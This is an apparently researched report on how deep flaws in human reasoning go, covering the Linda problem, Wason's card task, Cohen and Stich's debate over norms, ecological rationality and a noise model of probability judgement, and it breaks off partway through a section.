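# How deep the flaws in human rationality go, and why this is hard to measure

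## What a deep flaw in human reasoning would be

Research on human rationality measures how well people reason, judge and choose by some standard. For most of its history, philosophers studied the subject, and many of them thought reason was what made us human. In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists began to test this idea in the laboratory with short problems that seemed to have one right answer. Most people, including highly educated people, got some very easy-looking problems wrong, and they tended to make the same mistakes. Few researchers dispute the basic results, but they disagree about whether the errors come from lapses, low-effort methods that usually work, limits of the brain, or faulty standards for telling good reasoning from bad.

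Any claim that someone has reasoned badly needs a norm, which is a standard for judging an answer or choice right or wrong, such as a rule of logic or probability. A cognitive bias is a departure from a norm in a predictable direction, while noise is random variation in judgement. A kitchen scale is biased if it adds twenty grams to everything, and noisy if its readings vary randomly above and below the true weight. A heuristic is a simple rule that gives a usable answer with little information or computation, such as picking the busier of two restaurants in an unfamiliar town.

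Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, explained in the 1950s why people need such rules. Economists commonly modelled a chooser who knows every option, works out every consequence and takes the best. Simon objected that no actual person has the time, information or computing power to do this. In most chess positions, for example, no human can calculate the best move, even though one exists. On Simon's view, which he called bounded rationality, people search until they find an option that is good enough and then stop. A house seller might set a minimum price and take the first offer above it, without trying to estimate the offers still to come. A person can therefore miss the best answer because their time, information and computing power are limited, even if nothing is wrong with their reasoning.

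### The Linda problem

The most famous of the laboratory problems comes from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983). Participants were told about an invented woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants then ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable. The two that mattered were "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement."

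The norm here is the conjunction rule. The probability that two things are both true cannot exceed the probability of either one alone:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

The inequality holds because the second factor is never more than 1. Suppose that 5 in 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and that nine in ten of those tellers are feminists. Then 4.5 in 100 are feminist bank tellers. Requiring the tellers to be feminists as well can't raise the number, however well feminism suits Linda.

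Of 88 undergraduates with no training in statistics, 89% ranked the feminist bank teller as more probable than the bank teller. So did 90% of 53 graduate and medical students who had taken some statistics, and 85% of 32 doctoral students in decision science at Stanford's business school. Tversky and Kahneman then dropped the six other statements and asked 142 undergraduates which of the remaining two was more probable, and 85% chose the feminist bank teller. Random guessing would have produced about 50%, so the errors reflect a systematic bias rather than noise.

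Tversky and Kahneman attribute this error to the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how probable something is by how well it matches a mental model or stereotype. Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller. When a separate group ranked the statements by resemblance alone, their average ranks correlated almost perfectly (.98) with the average ranks for probability. Practising physicians made the same error when they ranked possible symptoms of a patient with a blood clot in the lung. Most ranked shortness of breath together with partial paralysis as more probable than partial paralysis alone. Across five such problems, the physicians broke the conjunction rule 91% of the time.

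### The selection task

Peter Wason, a psychologist at University College London, had devised an equally stubborn logic problem some years earlier. Four cards lie on a table showing D, K, 3 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that every card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other, and the participant must name the cards to turn over to find out whether it is true.

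Only a D paired with something other than a 3 can break the rule, so the cards worth turning are the D and the 7, which might have a D on its back. Turning the 3 is useless because no letter on its back could break the rule. Wason and Shapiro (1971), in *Natural and contrived experience in a reasoning problem*, pooled four earlier experiments, in which 5 of 128 students chose correctly. The most common answer, from 59 students, was the pair of cards that the rule mentions (here the D and the 3), and another 42 chose only the first of these.

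Wason and Shapiro tried to help twelve students by first having them turn over 24 cards one at a time and say whether each one made the rule true, made it false or was irrelevant. The students made almost no errors, but only two of them then solved the task. The other ten could recognise a counterexample but did not look for one. Changing the subject matter helped more. When the rule was "Every time I go to Manchester I travel by car" and the cards showed Manchester, Leeds, car and train, 10 of 16 students solved the task, compared with 2 of 16 when the cards showed letters and numbers.

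That last result calls for caution because the groups were small and, according to Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics*, Griggs and Cox could not reproduce the benefit of the travel rule with American students in 1982. They did find that most people choose correctly when the rule sets a minimum age for drinking beer. So some kinds of familiar content, but not all, can help a great deal.

Both problems remain hard for people who have never heard of them. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* (Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues, 2021) analysed the answers of 2,643 pupils aged 16 to 18 in Luxembourg. Only 14% solved the card task with letters and numbers, and 16% solved a version of the Linda problem with three statements to rank. A card task about postage was solved by 29%, but it always came after the abstract one, so practice may explain part of the gain. Success on one puzzle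 also did little to predict success on another. Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when the same people tend to solve all the items in a set, was only 0.21. A handful of very hard items will lower alpha, but the result gives no support to the idea of a single defect that some people have and others lack.

### Competence and performance

One wrong answer does not show that a person lacks the ability to get it right. Linguists met this problem first, and in the 1960s Noam Chomsky separated competence, the rules of grammar a speaker has internalized, from performance, what the speaker actually says or accepts. *Reason and Rationality* (Samuels, Stich and Faucher, 1999) illustrates the difference with the sentence "What what what he wanted cost would buy in Germany was amazing." The sentence is grammatical and means that what you could buy in Germany for the price of the thing he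 wanted was amazing. Nearly everyone who hears it rejects it, because short-term memory cannot keep track of clauses nested three deep. This is a performance error, since the listener's knowledge of grammar is intact.

When linguists' distinction between competence and performance is applied to reasoning, competence is what a person's reasoning abilities allow, and performance is what the person does on a given day, perhaps while tired, drunk or distracted. Samuels and colleagues point out that although it makes no sense to ask whether French or Chinese grammar is correct, it does make sense to ask whether someone's rules of reasoning are correct. A sober, attentive person could follow their own rules of inference perfectly and still go wrong because the rules are bad. That would be a competence error, which has no equivalent in linguistics.

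### Four depths

The depth of a flaw is how much of the mind would have to change for the error to disappear. The distinction between competence and performance gives only two levels, which is too coarse for the evidence. The four levels below are this report's own.

The shallowest flaw is a slip of attention, in which a person knows the rule and accepts that it decides the matter, but fails to apply it. For example, someone might skim eight statements about Linda and not notice that one of them contains another. A second look is enough to correct this. Slips may well explain a good part of the failure among people with statistical training. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses to rate the probability of only the two key statements, 36% committed the fallacy, far below the 85% among the doctoral students who had ranked all eight. (These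 were different students at partly different universities, so the comparison is loose.) Slips do not explain the errors of untrained undergraduates, 82% of whom committed the fallacy on the same two-statement rating task. In interviews afterwards, most such participants said they had noticed the overlap but had not seen why it mattered.

An error may instead come from a replaceable shortcut. The person answers an easier question about resemblance instead of the one about probability, but could use a better method. A prompt or a lesson should then correct the error. Bruckmaier and colleagues describe one such prompt, in which participants imagine 200 women who fit Linda's description and realise that the bank tellers among them must outnumber the feminist bank tellers. Offering participants a $10 prize and asking which statement they would bet on had a weaker effect. Tversky and Kahneman found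 that 56% still chose the feminist bank teller. Guessing would give about the same figure, so it is hard to know how many of the rest understood why their answer was right.

A fixed limit of memory or speed would be a deeper flaw, because no lesson removes it. Samuels and colleagues retell an example in which people had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The median guess was 2,250, and for the same numbers in ascending order it was 512. The answer is 40,320. People ran out of time and extrapolated from the first few steps, so nobody concludes that they have false beliefs about multiplication. The Linda problem could be explained in a similar way. To work out properly how likely she is to work at a bank, a person would have to survey all the ways her life might have gone and add up those in which she does. No one can do that, so the brain routinely relies on resemblance,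 even in the rare case where a one-line argument would do. The weakness of this explanation is that the one-line argument takes hardly any memory, and most of the 64 trained students avoided the fallacy.

The deepest flaw would be a fault in the standards by which people recognise good reasoning. A person with such a fault could understand every word of the correct argument and still judge it worse than the incorrect one. Tversky and Kahneman tested nearly this. They showed 58 undergraduates two arguments, one stating that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, the other that Linda looks more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller, and 65% found the second more convincing. Wason met the same resistance in his card selection task. Bruckmaier and colleagues report that some of his subjects turned over the odd number, found the vowel that refuted the rule, and still maintained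 that they hadn't needed to turn that card. Another subject, quoted in the magazine Nautilus, was unhappy with the original choice but would have made it again.

Even so, the evidence for a fault this deep is mixed. Tversky and Kahneman report that untrained participants generally accept the conjunction rule in the abstract, and that most did not try to defend their answers. One explained, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." Physicians who learned of their own mistakes were surprised and dismayed, as people are when they break a standard they hold. Tversky and Kahneman compare the untrained participant to a young child who expects the amount of water to stay the same when someone pours it into a taller glass, but who is swayed by how the taller glass looks. Both have the right principle but give it too little weight. A central question in the dispute is whether this is a faulty standard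 or a good standard poorly applied.

So a tick beside one statement is consistent with a flaw at any of the four depths, and we can't tell which from the 85% figure. Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance doesn't settle it either. Slips and memory limits are performance errors, and a bad standard is a competence error, but a shortcut could be either, depending on whether the person also knows the better rule at some level.

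### What hangs on the answer

Pessimists attribute many of the classic errors to competence. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein wrote in 1976 that people "lack the correct programs for many important judgmental tasks," and the philosopher Stephen Stich argued in the 1980s that human competence could itself be irrational. Readers often attribute the pessimistic view to Kahneman and Tversky too, though Samuels and colleagues doubt that they would have endorsed it in this form. In the version that *Rethinking Rationality* (Samuels, Stich and Tremoulet, 2012) describes, some experts do master the correct rules, but the rules are hard to learn and use, and even experts often fall back on heuristics.

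Among the optimists, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that experiments of this kind could never show that ordinary people's competence at reasoning is faulty, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that many of the errors shrink or disappear when the problem is presented in a form that suits the human mind.

How deep human errors go affects how a far more capable mind would differ from a human one. If the errors are mostly slips and shortcuts, such a mind would resemble a careful, well-taught person who never gets tired. If they come from fixed limits, it would reach conclusions that no human could reach unaided, but a human with enough time and paper could check them step by step. Both of these are differences in degree. If people's standards for judging reasoning are faulty, the difference would be one of kind, because people might judge the better reasoning to be worse,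 and no amount of extra time, memory or teaching would be sure to close the gap.

Showing that a wrong answer reveals a deep flaw takes several steps, and each can fail. The standard used to judge the answer may be the wrong one. *From is to ought, and back* explains that the case against Wason's subjects depends on "if" in an ordinary sentence meaning what it means in a logic textbook. Once the standard is settled, researchers have to rule out that people misread the question or answered at random. The remaining errors may still disappear when people are offered money, taught or allowed to discuss the problem. Some apparent mistakes turn out to serve an unusual aim, and some poor answers are the best that a limited mind could have produced. Researchers can then measure how far people fall short by comparing them with known right answers and stronger players in games such as chess. Errors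 that everyone shares come late in the sequence because they are the hardest to find, since the people looking for them would be making them too. The comparison with a far more capable mind has to come after all these steps.

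## Choosing the standard for judging an answer wrong

An experiment on reasoning produces a count of answers, but a researcher needs a norm to judge which answers are right. Wason used propositional logic to judge that the few students who chose the D and the 7 in his card task were right. Tversky and Kahneman took their norm from probability theory. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) lists a dozen such rules that psychologists have used to diagnose errors. One is Bayes' rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Researchers have used it to accuse people both of clinging to their old estimates and of ignoring them.

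If researchers judge answers by the wrong standard, their conclusion that people reasoned badly is also wrong, no matter how many participants fail. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed taking the standard from people's own considered judgements, from experts, from rules of consistency, or from success in the world. The same answer can be right by one of these standards and wrong by another.

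### Cohen's argument

Cohen (1981), in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, argued that no experiment could show that ordinary people's competence at reasoning is faulty. Cohen began with the puzzle that psychologists had reported systematic errors in students' reasoning about logic and probability, yet modern societies recruit the people who run their most sophisticated institutions from those same students.

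Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, reconstructs Cohen's argument. A theory of how people ought to reason needs evidence, and for Cohen that evidence is intuition, meaning an untutored inclination to judge a particular inference good or bad. The theorist looks for the simplest set of rules that fits most of these judgements, allowing a few exceptions, much as physicists keep the ideal gas law although real gases depart from it slightly. A psychologist describing people's competence at reasoning starts from the same intuitions, simplifies them in the same way and so arrives at the same rules. Competence therefore always matches the norm. If some human competence turned out to be different, the intuitions it produced would be new evidence about the norm, and the norm would have to change.

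Cohen accepted that people make many mistakes, but on his view all of them are performance errors, like slips of the tongue.

His method for finding the norm comes from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman. John Rawls later named its end point reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's general rules agree with their particular judgements after the person has adjusted each to fit the other. Suppose a man believes that whatever regularly comes before an event causes it. He notices that this would make the cock's crow the cause of sunrise, which he can't accept, so he narrows the rule. The narrower rule then counts against a cold remedy he has always trusted, and this time he keeps the rule and gives up the remedy. Goodman held that rules and judgements need no justification beyond this agreement.

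Stich (1988), in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, separates two readings of Goodman's claim. Passing the test of reflective equilibrium might be what it means for a rule to be justified, or it might only be good evidence that the rule is justified. Cohen needs the first reading, which is stronger. If passing is only evidence, a rule could pass and still be bad, so human competence could be faulty.

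### Bad rules that survive reflection

Stich and Nisbett (1980), in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, had already argued against Goodman that bad rules do pass his test. Their main example is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that in a fair game an outcome becomes more likely the longer it fails to appear. Many gamblers bet this way, and there is little reason to think they would reject the rule if asked about it. Henry Coppée even taught it in *Elements of Logic* (revised edition 1874), a textbook first published when he was a professor of philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania. He claimed that if one face of a die has not come up in very many throws, its chances grow until it is almost certain to come up.

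Another example concerns medical treatment. Participants see figures like these:

| | Cured | Not cured | Share cured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 581 | 83 | 87.5% |
| No treatment | 287 | 41 | 87.5% |

The treatment makes no difference, but many participants conclude that it works. Some point to the 581 cures, and others add that most treated patients recovered. When asked, they endorse the rule behind their answer, which is that if B often follows A, then A makes B more likely.

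Goodman's defenders can reply that these people have not reflected enough. Stich and Nisbett agree that a gambler will often drop the fallacy when asked how past throws could affect the next one. But they also got a few people who rejected the fallacy to doubt themselves, by arguing that a fair coin must produce roughly equal numbers of heads and tails in the long run, so extra tails must follow a run of heads. (This argument is wrong. After ten heads in a row, another 1,000 throws will produce 500 heads on average, for a total of 510 in 1,010, or 50.5%. The share of heads gets close to half without any extra tails.) They stopped on moral grounds before converting anyone, so they did not show how far such persuasion could go. They also admit that they have better evidence that people make these errors than that people would stand by them on reflection. Stich later argued that the mere possibility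 that people would stand by them is enough, because if the gambler's fallacy could pass the test for some group, passing the test cannot be what justification means.

Cohen answered a later version of the objection, from Stich's book *The Fragmentation of Reason*. *Evaluating Cognitive Strategies* (Stich, 1991) quotes Cohen's two main points. First, Cohen wrote that everyone in the dispute believes they could in principle teach anyone else the correct rules. Second, he allowed that people might reach different equilibria in ethics, because they can value different possible worlds, but not in reasoning, because "there is only one world to be known." Stich replied to the first point that nobody could teach the correct rules to every patient with senile dementia, unless "in principle" makes the claim trivial. He admitted he had no answer to the second.

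Stich's reply about patients does little to weaken Cohen's theory, which was about normal adults. The main problem for Cohen is that teaching can instil bad rules as well as good ones, so we can't identify the correct rules by what people can be brought to accept. The point that there is only one world may also count against him. If reasoning is correct because it helps people to know the world, then the standard depends on what the world is like, and human intuitions could fall short of it.

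Stich had another objection, based on the comparison with language. French and Korean speakers have different grammatical competences, and people may likewise differ in their competence at reasoning. Cohen's method would then produce several norms. If each person's norm is right for that person, even a very bad inference is correct for anyone whose norm allows it. If the majority's norm is right for everyone, an error becomes correct when most people's norm allows it.

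Stich and Nisbett first proposed that a rule is justified if it is in reflective equilibrium for the recognised authorities on that kind of inference. This fits how educated people behave. Many find it odd that the children of very tall parents are, on average, shorter than their parents, but they accept it when they learn that statisticians agree on it. Stich and Nisbett rejected the proposal in the same paper because it would make it contradictory to say "the experts accept this rule, but they are wrong". They concluded that calling a rule justified means saying that it fits the considered practice of whichever people the speaker thinks appropriate. On that view, some disputes about reasoning cannot be resolved rationally. Coppée was also an authority of a kind in his day, and deferring to experts cannot correct errors that they all share.

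### Charity and evolution

Two other arguments are meant to establish, without experiments, that people must be largely rational. The first is that we can't understand other people unless we credit them with sensible beliefs, a requirement philosophers call charity. Stich attributes a strong version to the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, on which describing someone in terms of beliefs and desires presupposes that the person is fully rational. On this view, if someone seems to hold contradictory beliefs, we can't coherently describe what they believe. It also follows that anything that reasons must reason rationally, because reasoning consists of forming new beliefs from old ones.

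Stich's counterexample is the people in the card task who saw a card refute the rule and still denied that they had needed to turn it over. They understood the problem, and we have no difficulty saying what they believed. His explanation is that we assume other people are similar to ourselves, not perfectly rational, so we are baffled only by errors we can't imagine making.

Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, also started from similarity. He argued that an interpreter has to share most of our beliefs to understand us. An all-knowing interpreter is conceivable, and all of that interpreter's beliefs would be true, so most of ours must be true too. Stich objects that this assumes what it sets out to prove, because such an interpreter could understand us only if most of our beliefs were true. Even if Davidson is right, a person can hold thousands of true beliefs about everyday things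 and still reason badly about probability. And if Stich is right that interpretation rests on similarity, an error that everyone makes will never prevent us from understanding each other.

The other argument is that natural selection would have removed bad reasoners. The philosopher Jerry Fodor wrote that organisms "either know the elements of logic or become posthumous." Stich spells out the reasoning, which he says Dennett and other writers only hint at. True beliefs help an animal to survive, so selection favours ways of reasoning that usually produce them, and such ways of reasoning are rational.

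Stich rejects both premises. He disputes the idea that selection favours truth by citing experiments in which the psychologist John Garcia and his colleagues gave rats distinctively flavoured food or water and then made them ill with radiation. After one episode the rats avoided the flavour, and other laboratories found the same effect when the radiation came as much as 12 hours after the meal. Suppose that food causes only two in ten of the illnesses rats suffer in the wild. A rat that always blames its last unusual meal will be wrong eight times out of ten, but it will lose only a few harmless meals, whereas failing to avoid the two poisons could kill it. Stich had no figures for wild rats, but his argument required only that selection could produce such a habit.

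Stich argues against the other premise with the example of a toad that learns in a single trial to avoid a noxious millipede, yet keeps swallowing airgun pellets rolled past it until it can hardly move. Its method of judging food works well for the things toads normally meet, but not for pellets. Stich thinks many human errors arise in the same way, when people apply a rule that works in one setting to problems their ancestors never faced, such as estimating the risk of a reactor failure.

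These replies refute the claim that evolution guarantees rationality, but they don't show that people reason badly. People probably still do fairly well on problems that mattered for survival over many generations.

### Coherence and correspondence

Most of the norms in the classic experiments test coherence, which is agreement among a person's own judgements. The alternative is correspondence, or agreement between judgements and the world, which researchers measure by accuracy, health, income or survival. Arkes and colleagues show that a person's judgements can meet one standard and fail the other. A person who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and gives a 1% chance that it does, is perfectly coherent. The South African government under Thabo Mbeki held a similar belief and delayed treatment, which by one estimate led to some 330,000 deaths. A person who gives a 99.9% chance that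 HIV causes AIDS and a 1% chance that it doesn't is incoherent, because the two figures add up to more than 100%, but is far closer to the truth.

The usual reason for caring about coherence is that incoherent people will lose money. The best-known form of the argument concerns transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Suppose a woman prefers a red mug to a blue one, a blue mug to a green one, and a green mug to a red one. She owns the green mug and will pay $1 to exchange any mug for one she prefers.

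| Trade | She gives | She gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Green mug and $1 | Blue mug | $1 |
| 2 | Blue mug and $1 | Red mug | $2 |
| 3 | Red mug and $1 | Green mug | $3 |

After three trades she has the mug she started with and $3 less. A trader could repeat the cycle until her money ran out, which is why economists call her a money pump.

For this to happen in practice, someone has to know her preferences, and she has to keep paying without noticing the pattern. Arkes and colleagues searched the literature and found 107 articles on the topic, but no demonstration of a real person being exploited this way.

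They then looked at preference reversals. A typical case is a person who chooses a lottery ticket with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but sets a lower selling price on the ticket they chose, say $3 against $5. A trader can sell this person the long shot for $5, swap it for the safer ticket, and buy that back for $3, at a profit of $2. Their search found 1,036 articles, but only four tested whether reversals cost people anything. In one, reversals fell from about 33% of choices to fewer than 5% after nine rounds of exploitation. In another, a group's reversals fell from 55 to one after three trades. In a third, the number of reversals was already low and did not fall, but the average loss from each fell by 39%. One of the three authors also asked the roughly 1,000 members of a mailing list for decision researchers for examples of costly incoherence.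 They suggested ten studies. Only one seemed worth a closer look, an experiment in which people placed bets that broke the conjunction rule, but the bets were hypothetical.

Arkes and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence that incoherence does harm is not evidence that it does none. Many researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test. The four studies don't show that incoherence is harmless either. People lost money in them, and changed their behaviour when the losses were immediate and came from the same mistake each time. Someone choosing a pension or a cancer treatment may never get to choose again. The studies do suggest that this kind of incoherence is shallow, since a few losses removed most of it.

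There is some evidence that coherence and accuracy can be unrelated. In a study of 125 academics, nearly all of them economists, the consistency of their beliefs about prostate cancer screening had a correlation of zero with the accuracy of those beliefs. This is one study on one topic. Full coherence is also out of reach for anyone with many beliefs. Arkes and colleagues imagine a person who holds 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances and wants to compare every pair. That makes 4,498,500 pairs. (They put the time needed at over six years of working days, at one second a pair, but it comes to about 156 eight-hour days. Either way, nobody is going to do it.)

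The economist Amartya Sen raised a more basic problem, that choices alone can't show whether a person is irrational. In his example, a polite dinner guest takes nothing when one apple is left in the basket, but takes an apple when there are two. This breaks a standard rule of consistent choice, which forbids an extra option from reversing a preference between the others. A defender of the rule can say that "the last apple" and "one of two apples" are different options, but only by taking the guest's manners into account.

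One version of the card task raises the same difficulty. Gigerenzer and Hug gave participants the rule that if an employee works at the weekend, they get a weekday off, and asked which employee files could show that someone had broken it. Of those who took the employee's side, 75% chose the files for "worked on the weekend" and "did not get a day off," as logic requires. Most of those who took the employer's side chose "did not work on the weekend" and "did get a day off." Their choice was wrong by the textbook meaning of "if," but right if their aim was to catch employees taking days off that they hadn't earned.

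### Ecological rationality

Gigerenzer and his colleagues propose judging a method of reasoning by how well it achieves a person's goals in a particular environment. They call this standard ecological rationality. To apply it, a researcher identifies the goal, the available methods and the structure of the environment, then works out which method best achieves the goal there.

Suppose the task is to predict which of two investments will do better. A linear model gives each clue a weight and adds up the results. A simpler rule chooses the investment favoured by the most informative clue, and moves to the next clue only if there is a tie. The simpler rule looks worse by the standard of coherence, because it throws information away and can lead to circular preferences that make a money pump possible.

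In many environments, however, the simple rule gives the same answers as the linear model. If three yes-or-no clues have weights of 4, 2 and 1, the last two together can contribute at most 3, so they can never outweigh the first and there is no need to add them up. Arkes and colleagues cite a study of 51 environments in which this condition or one of two similar ones held in 90% to 97% of comparisons. They also report Gigerenzer and Brighton's 2009 finding that in such environments the simple rule is likely to predict better than the linear model when both learn from a small sample. The linear model has to estimate more numbers, so chance patterns in the sample are more likely to distort it. In these conditions, a person who ignores most of the evidence can be more accurate than one who weighs all of it.

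Critics reply that this excuses too much. The forum post *The Rationality Wars* objects that plenty of naturally occurring situations also fool simple heuristics. Stich's toad illustrates how a rule can work very well in one environment and fail badly in another. People now have to judge medical statistics, insurance and forensic evidence, and a method that would have worked well for a hunter-gatherer can still lead a doctor to misjudge a patient's case.

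Arkes and colleagues describe an experiment that gives this reply some support. Lindsey, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave legal professionals and law students the files of two realistic rape cases, with the DNA evidence stated either as conditional probabilities or as counts of people. The two versions were logically equivalent, but 45% of the professionals found the defendant guilty when they read probabilities and 32% did when they read counts. No real defendant was on trial, but in a real court incoherence on that scale would do serious harm to defendants rather than to the jurists judging them. Studies that look for losses to the incoherent person would miss that harm. Ecological rationality need not excuse such errors, since it can judge a method that fails in a modern courtroom to be a bad method for that setting. Arkes and colleagues explicitly reject Cohen's claim that experiments cannot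 demonstrate bias.

### How the norm changes the depth of an error

A roulette player keeps betting on 17 because he thinks it is overdue, and he still defends this reasoning after careful thought. On Cohen's view, if people in general would defend it too, the rule he is following belongs to the norm and he has made no mistake. If they wouldn't, he has made a performance error. By the standard of modern experts, his own standard of reasoning is faulty, which is the deepest kind of flaw.

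Judged by coherence, whether the player is wrong depends on what else they believe. A player who accepts that past spins don't affect the next one is contradicting themselves, but one who thinks the wheel makes up for past results may be entirely consistent. Judged by success, the bet on 17 is no worse than any other, because every number on a fair wheel has the same chance. The belief costs money only if it leads the player to stake more or stay longer. Stich and Nisbett note that a similar rule works well for someone waiting for a lift, which really does become more likely to arrive in the next few seconds the longer the wait has been. On that account, the player is applying a good shortcut to a situation it doesn't fit.

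So the same behaviour can count as anything from no error to a fault in the player's standards, depending on the norm. The choice of norm matters far more for claims about faulty standards than for shallow errors. A student who overlooks that one statement about Linda contains another, for example, has fallen short by their own standards as well as by those of probability theory. Cohen's norm rules out faulty standards before anyone collects data, so people's passing it is no evidence of how deep their errors go. The evidence is most persuasive where the norms agree, as they do for the table of cures. The belief that the treatment works conflicts with the figures, statisticians reject it, and anyone who pays for the treatment gets nothing in return.

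## Telling a reasoning error from a misunderstanding or random noise

Even when every norm gives the same right answer, a wrong answer does not prove that someone reasoned badly. They may have understood the question differently from the researcher and answered their own version of it correctly. They may also have used the right method with an unreliable memory, which makes their answers vary at random. This variation matters because errors in opposite directions often don't cancel out in judgements of probability.

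### What "probable" and "and" can mean

Most participants in the Linda problem ranked "bank teller and feminist" above "bank teller", but they may not have read the statements as the researchers intended. In everyday English "probable" can mean plausible, and extra detail often makes a story more plausible.

The shorter statement is ambiguous too. Someone who sees "Linda is a bank teller" in the same list as the longer statement may take it to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist. In the earlier example, 5 in 100 women like Linda were bank tellers and nine in ten of those were feminists, so 4.5 in 100 were feminist bank tellers and 0.5 in 100 were bank tellers who weren't feminists. Someone who reads the statement this way is right to choose the feminist bank teller.

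The word "and" can also refer to everyone in either of two groups, rather than only the people in both. A discount for "students and pensioners", for example, goes to anyone in either group. If "bank tellers and feminists" is read this way, it must include more people than "bank tellers" alone.

Experimenters can prevent these misreadings. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) reviews studies in which people bet on outcomes, so the word "probability" never comes up. In other studies, participants chose among "A", "A and B" and "A and not B", which leaves little reason to read "A" as "A and not B". Between 10% and 50% of answers in such studies still broke the conjunction rule, compared with over 80% in the original problem. So misunderstanding may explain a large share of the original errors, but not all of them.

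### Counting women like Linda

Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 1999 that the mind handles frequencies better than probabilities of single events. In a frequency version of the Linda problem, participants read about a number of women who fit Linda's description, then estimate how many are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. Costello and Watts report that this typically lowers the error rate to between 20% and 40%.

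The rate could fall for at least two reasons. The new question may be clearer, because "probable" has several meanings and "how many" has only one. In that case, many of the original answers were never errors. But picturing a group of bank tellers also makes it easier to see that the feminists among them are a smaller group. If that is why the rate falls, the original answers were real errors, and the new wording helped people avoid them.

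Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed about whether frequencies eliminate the conjunction effect, so they ran joint experiments with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001), Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman call this an adversarial collaboration, in which both sides agree beforehand on the tests that will settle a dispute. Hertwig claimed that frequencies do eliminate the effect, and that Kahneman and Tversky had found it with frequencies only because some participants took "bank tellers and feminists" to mean members of either group. He proposed the wordings "and are" and "who are" to remove the ambiguity.

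Researchers can test for the effect by counting the individuals who break the rule when they judge both statements, or by giving the statements to separate groups and comparing the average estimates. Costello and Watts cite the joint experiments as evidence that frequencies can remove the effect from group averages, but not from individual answers. Both can be true because averages can obey the rule while many individuals break it. For example, if two people in five estimate one more feminist bank teller than bank tellers, and the other three estimate ten fewer, the average still obeys the rule.

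A much larger replication supports Kahneman on the meaning of "and". In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison between groups with 1,032 participants, using descriptions of Linda and of a man called James. The effect appeared for Linda even when participants estimated frequencies, and the results did not support ambiguity as the explanation. There was no effect for James, which is why FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. The effect therefore depends on the description, and we can't infer from the rate found with Linda how often people make this error in general.

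### How random errors produce a bias

Costello, a computer scientist, and Watts, a physicist, think that people estimate probabilities by a correct method and that random memory errors produce the biases in their estimates. In their model, a person estimates how often it rains by recalling past days and counting the rainy ones. The person has a small probability d of misreading each memory, and so counting a rainy day as dry or a dry day as rainy.

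Suppose that d is 0.1 and that 10 of 100 remembered days were rainy. On average the person misreads one of the rainy days as dry, which leaves nine. They also misread nine of the 90 dry days as rainy, which brings the count to 18. The true proportion is 0.1, but the average estimate is 0.18. If 90 of the 100 days were rainy, the same calculation gives 81 + 1 = 82, so a true 0.9 becomes 0.82. For a true proportion P, the formula is:

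average estimate = (1 − d)P + d(1 − P) = (1 − 2d)P + d

Memories of wet and dry days are equally likely to be misread. The bias arises because, when rain is rare, there are many more dry days to misread. The two kinds of error balance only when the true proportion of wet days is 0.5.

This matches a bias called conservatism, in which people's estimates stay too far from 0 and 1. The model also explains why people's estimates for the parts add up to more than their estimate for the whole. If someone gives separate estimates for the chances of dying from heart disease, cancer and any other natural cause, each estimate contains an extra d. A single estimate for all natural causes contains only one extra d, so the parts exceed the whole by 2d, or 0.2 in this example. For two outcomes that cover every possibility, such as rain and no rain, the model predicts an average total of exactly 1, and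 experiments find this too. Tversky and Koehler's earlier explanation needed a separate rule for that case.

Costello and Watts (2018), in *Probability Theory Plus Noise*, argue that noise pulls judgements towards the middle when people estimate how common something is, but pushes them away from it when people draw an inference from evidence. A researcher therefore can't correct for noise by adjusting every answer in the same direction.

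In the Linda example, when d is 0.1, the true figures of 5 and 4.5 in 100 become average estimates of 14 and 13.6 in 100. An estimate drawn from 100 memories typically differs from its average by about 3 points, so each of the two has close to an even chance of coming out higher. The fallacy should be most common when the combined event is nearly as likely as the rarer of its two parts.

One of Tversky and Kahneman's other problems fits this pattern. Participants judged whether it was more probable that a Mr F. had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. 58% committed the fallacy, but only 29% did when the second statement gave the age of an unrelated Mr G. instead. Men who have had heart attacks tend to be older, so adding Mr F.'s age lowers the probability only a little, and less than adding Mr G.'s age, which has nothing to do with Mr F.'s heart.

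Other results count against Tversky and Kahneman's view that resemblance explains the fallacy. Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen found in 1991 that people broke the rule just as often when a statement combined facts about two different people, such as "Linda is a feminist and Bill plays jazz." People also broke it when judging the features of imaginary aliens, about whom nobody has a stereotype. Resemblance may still contribute to the Linda result, but people make the same error without it.

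### A sum in which the noise cancels

To test their model, Costello and Watts looked for a combination of estimates in which the noise should disappear. Probability theory requires that for any two events:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

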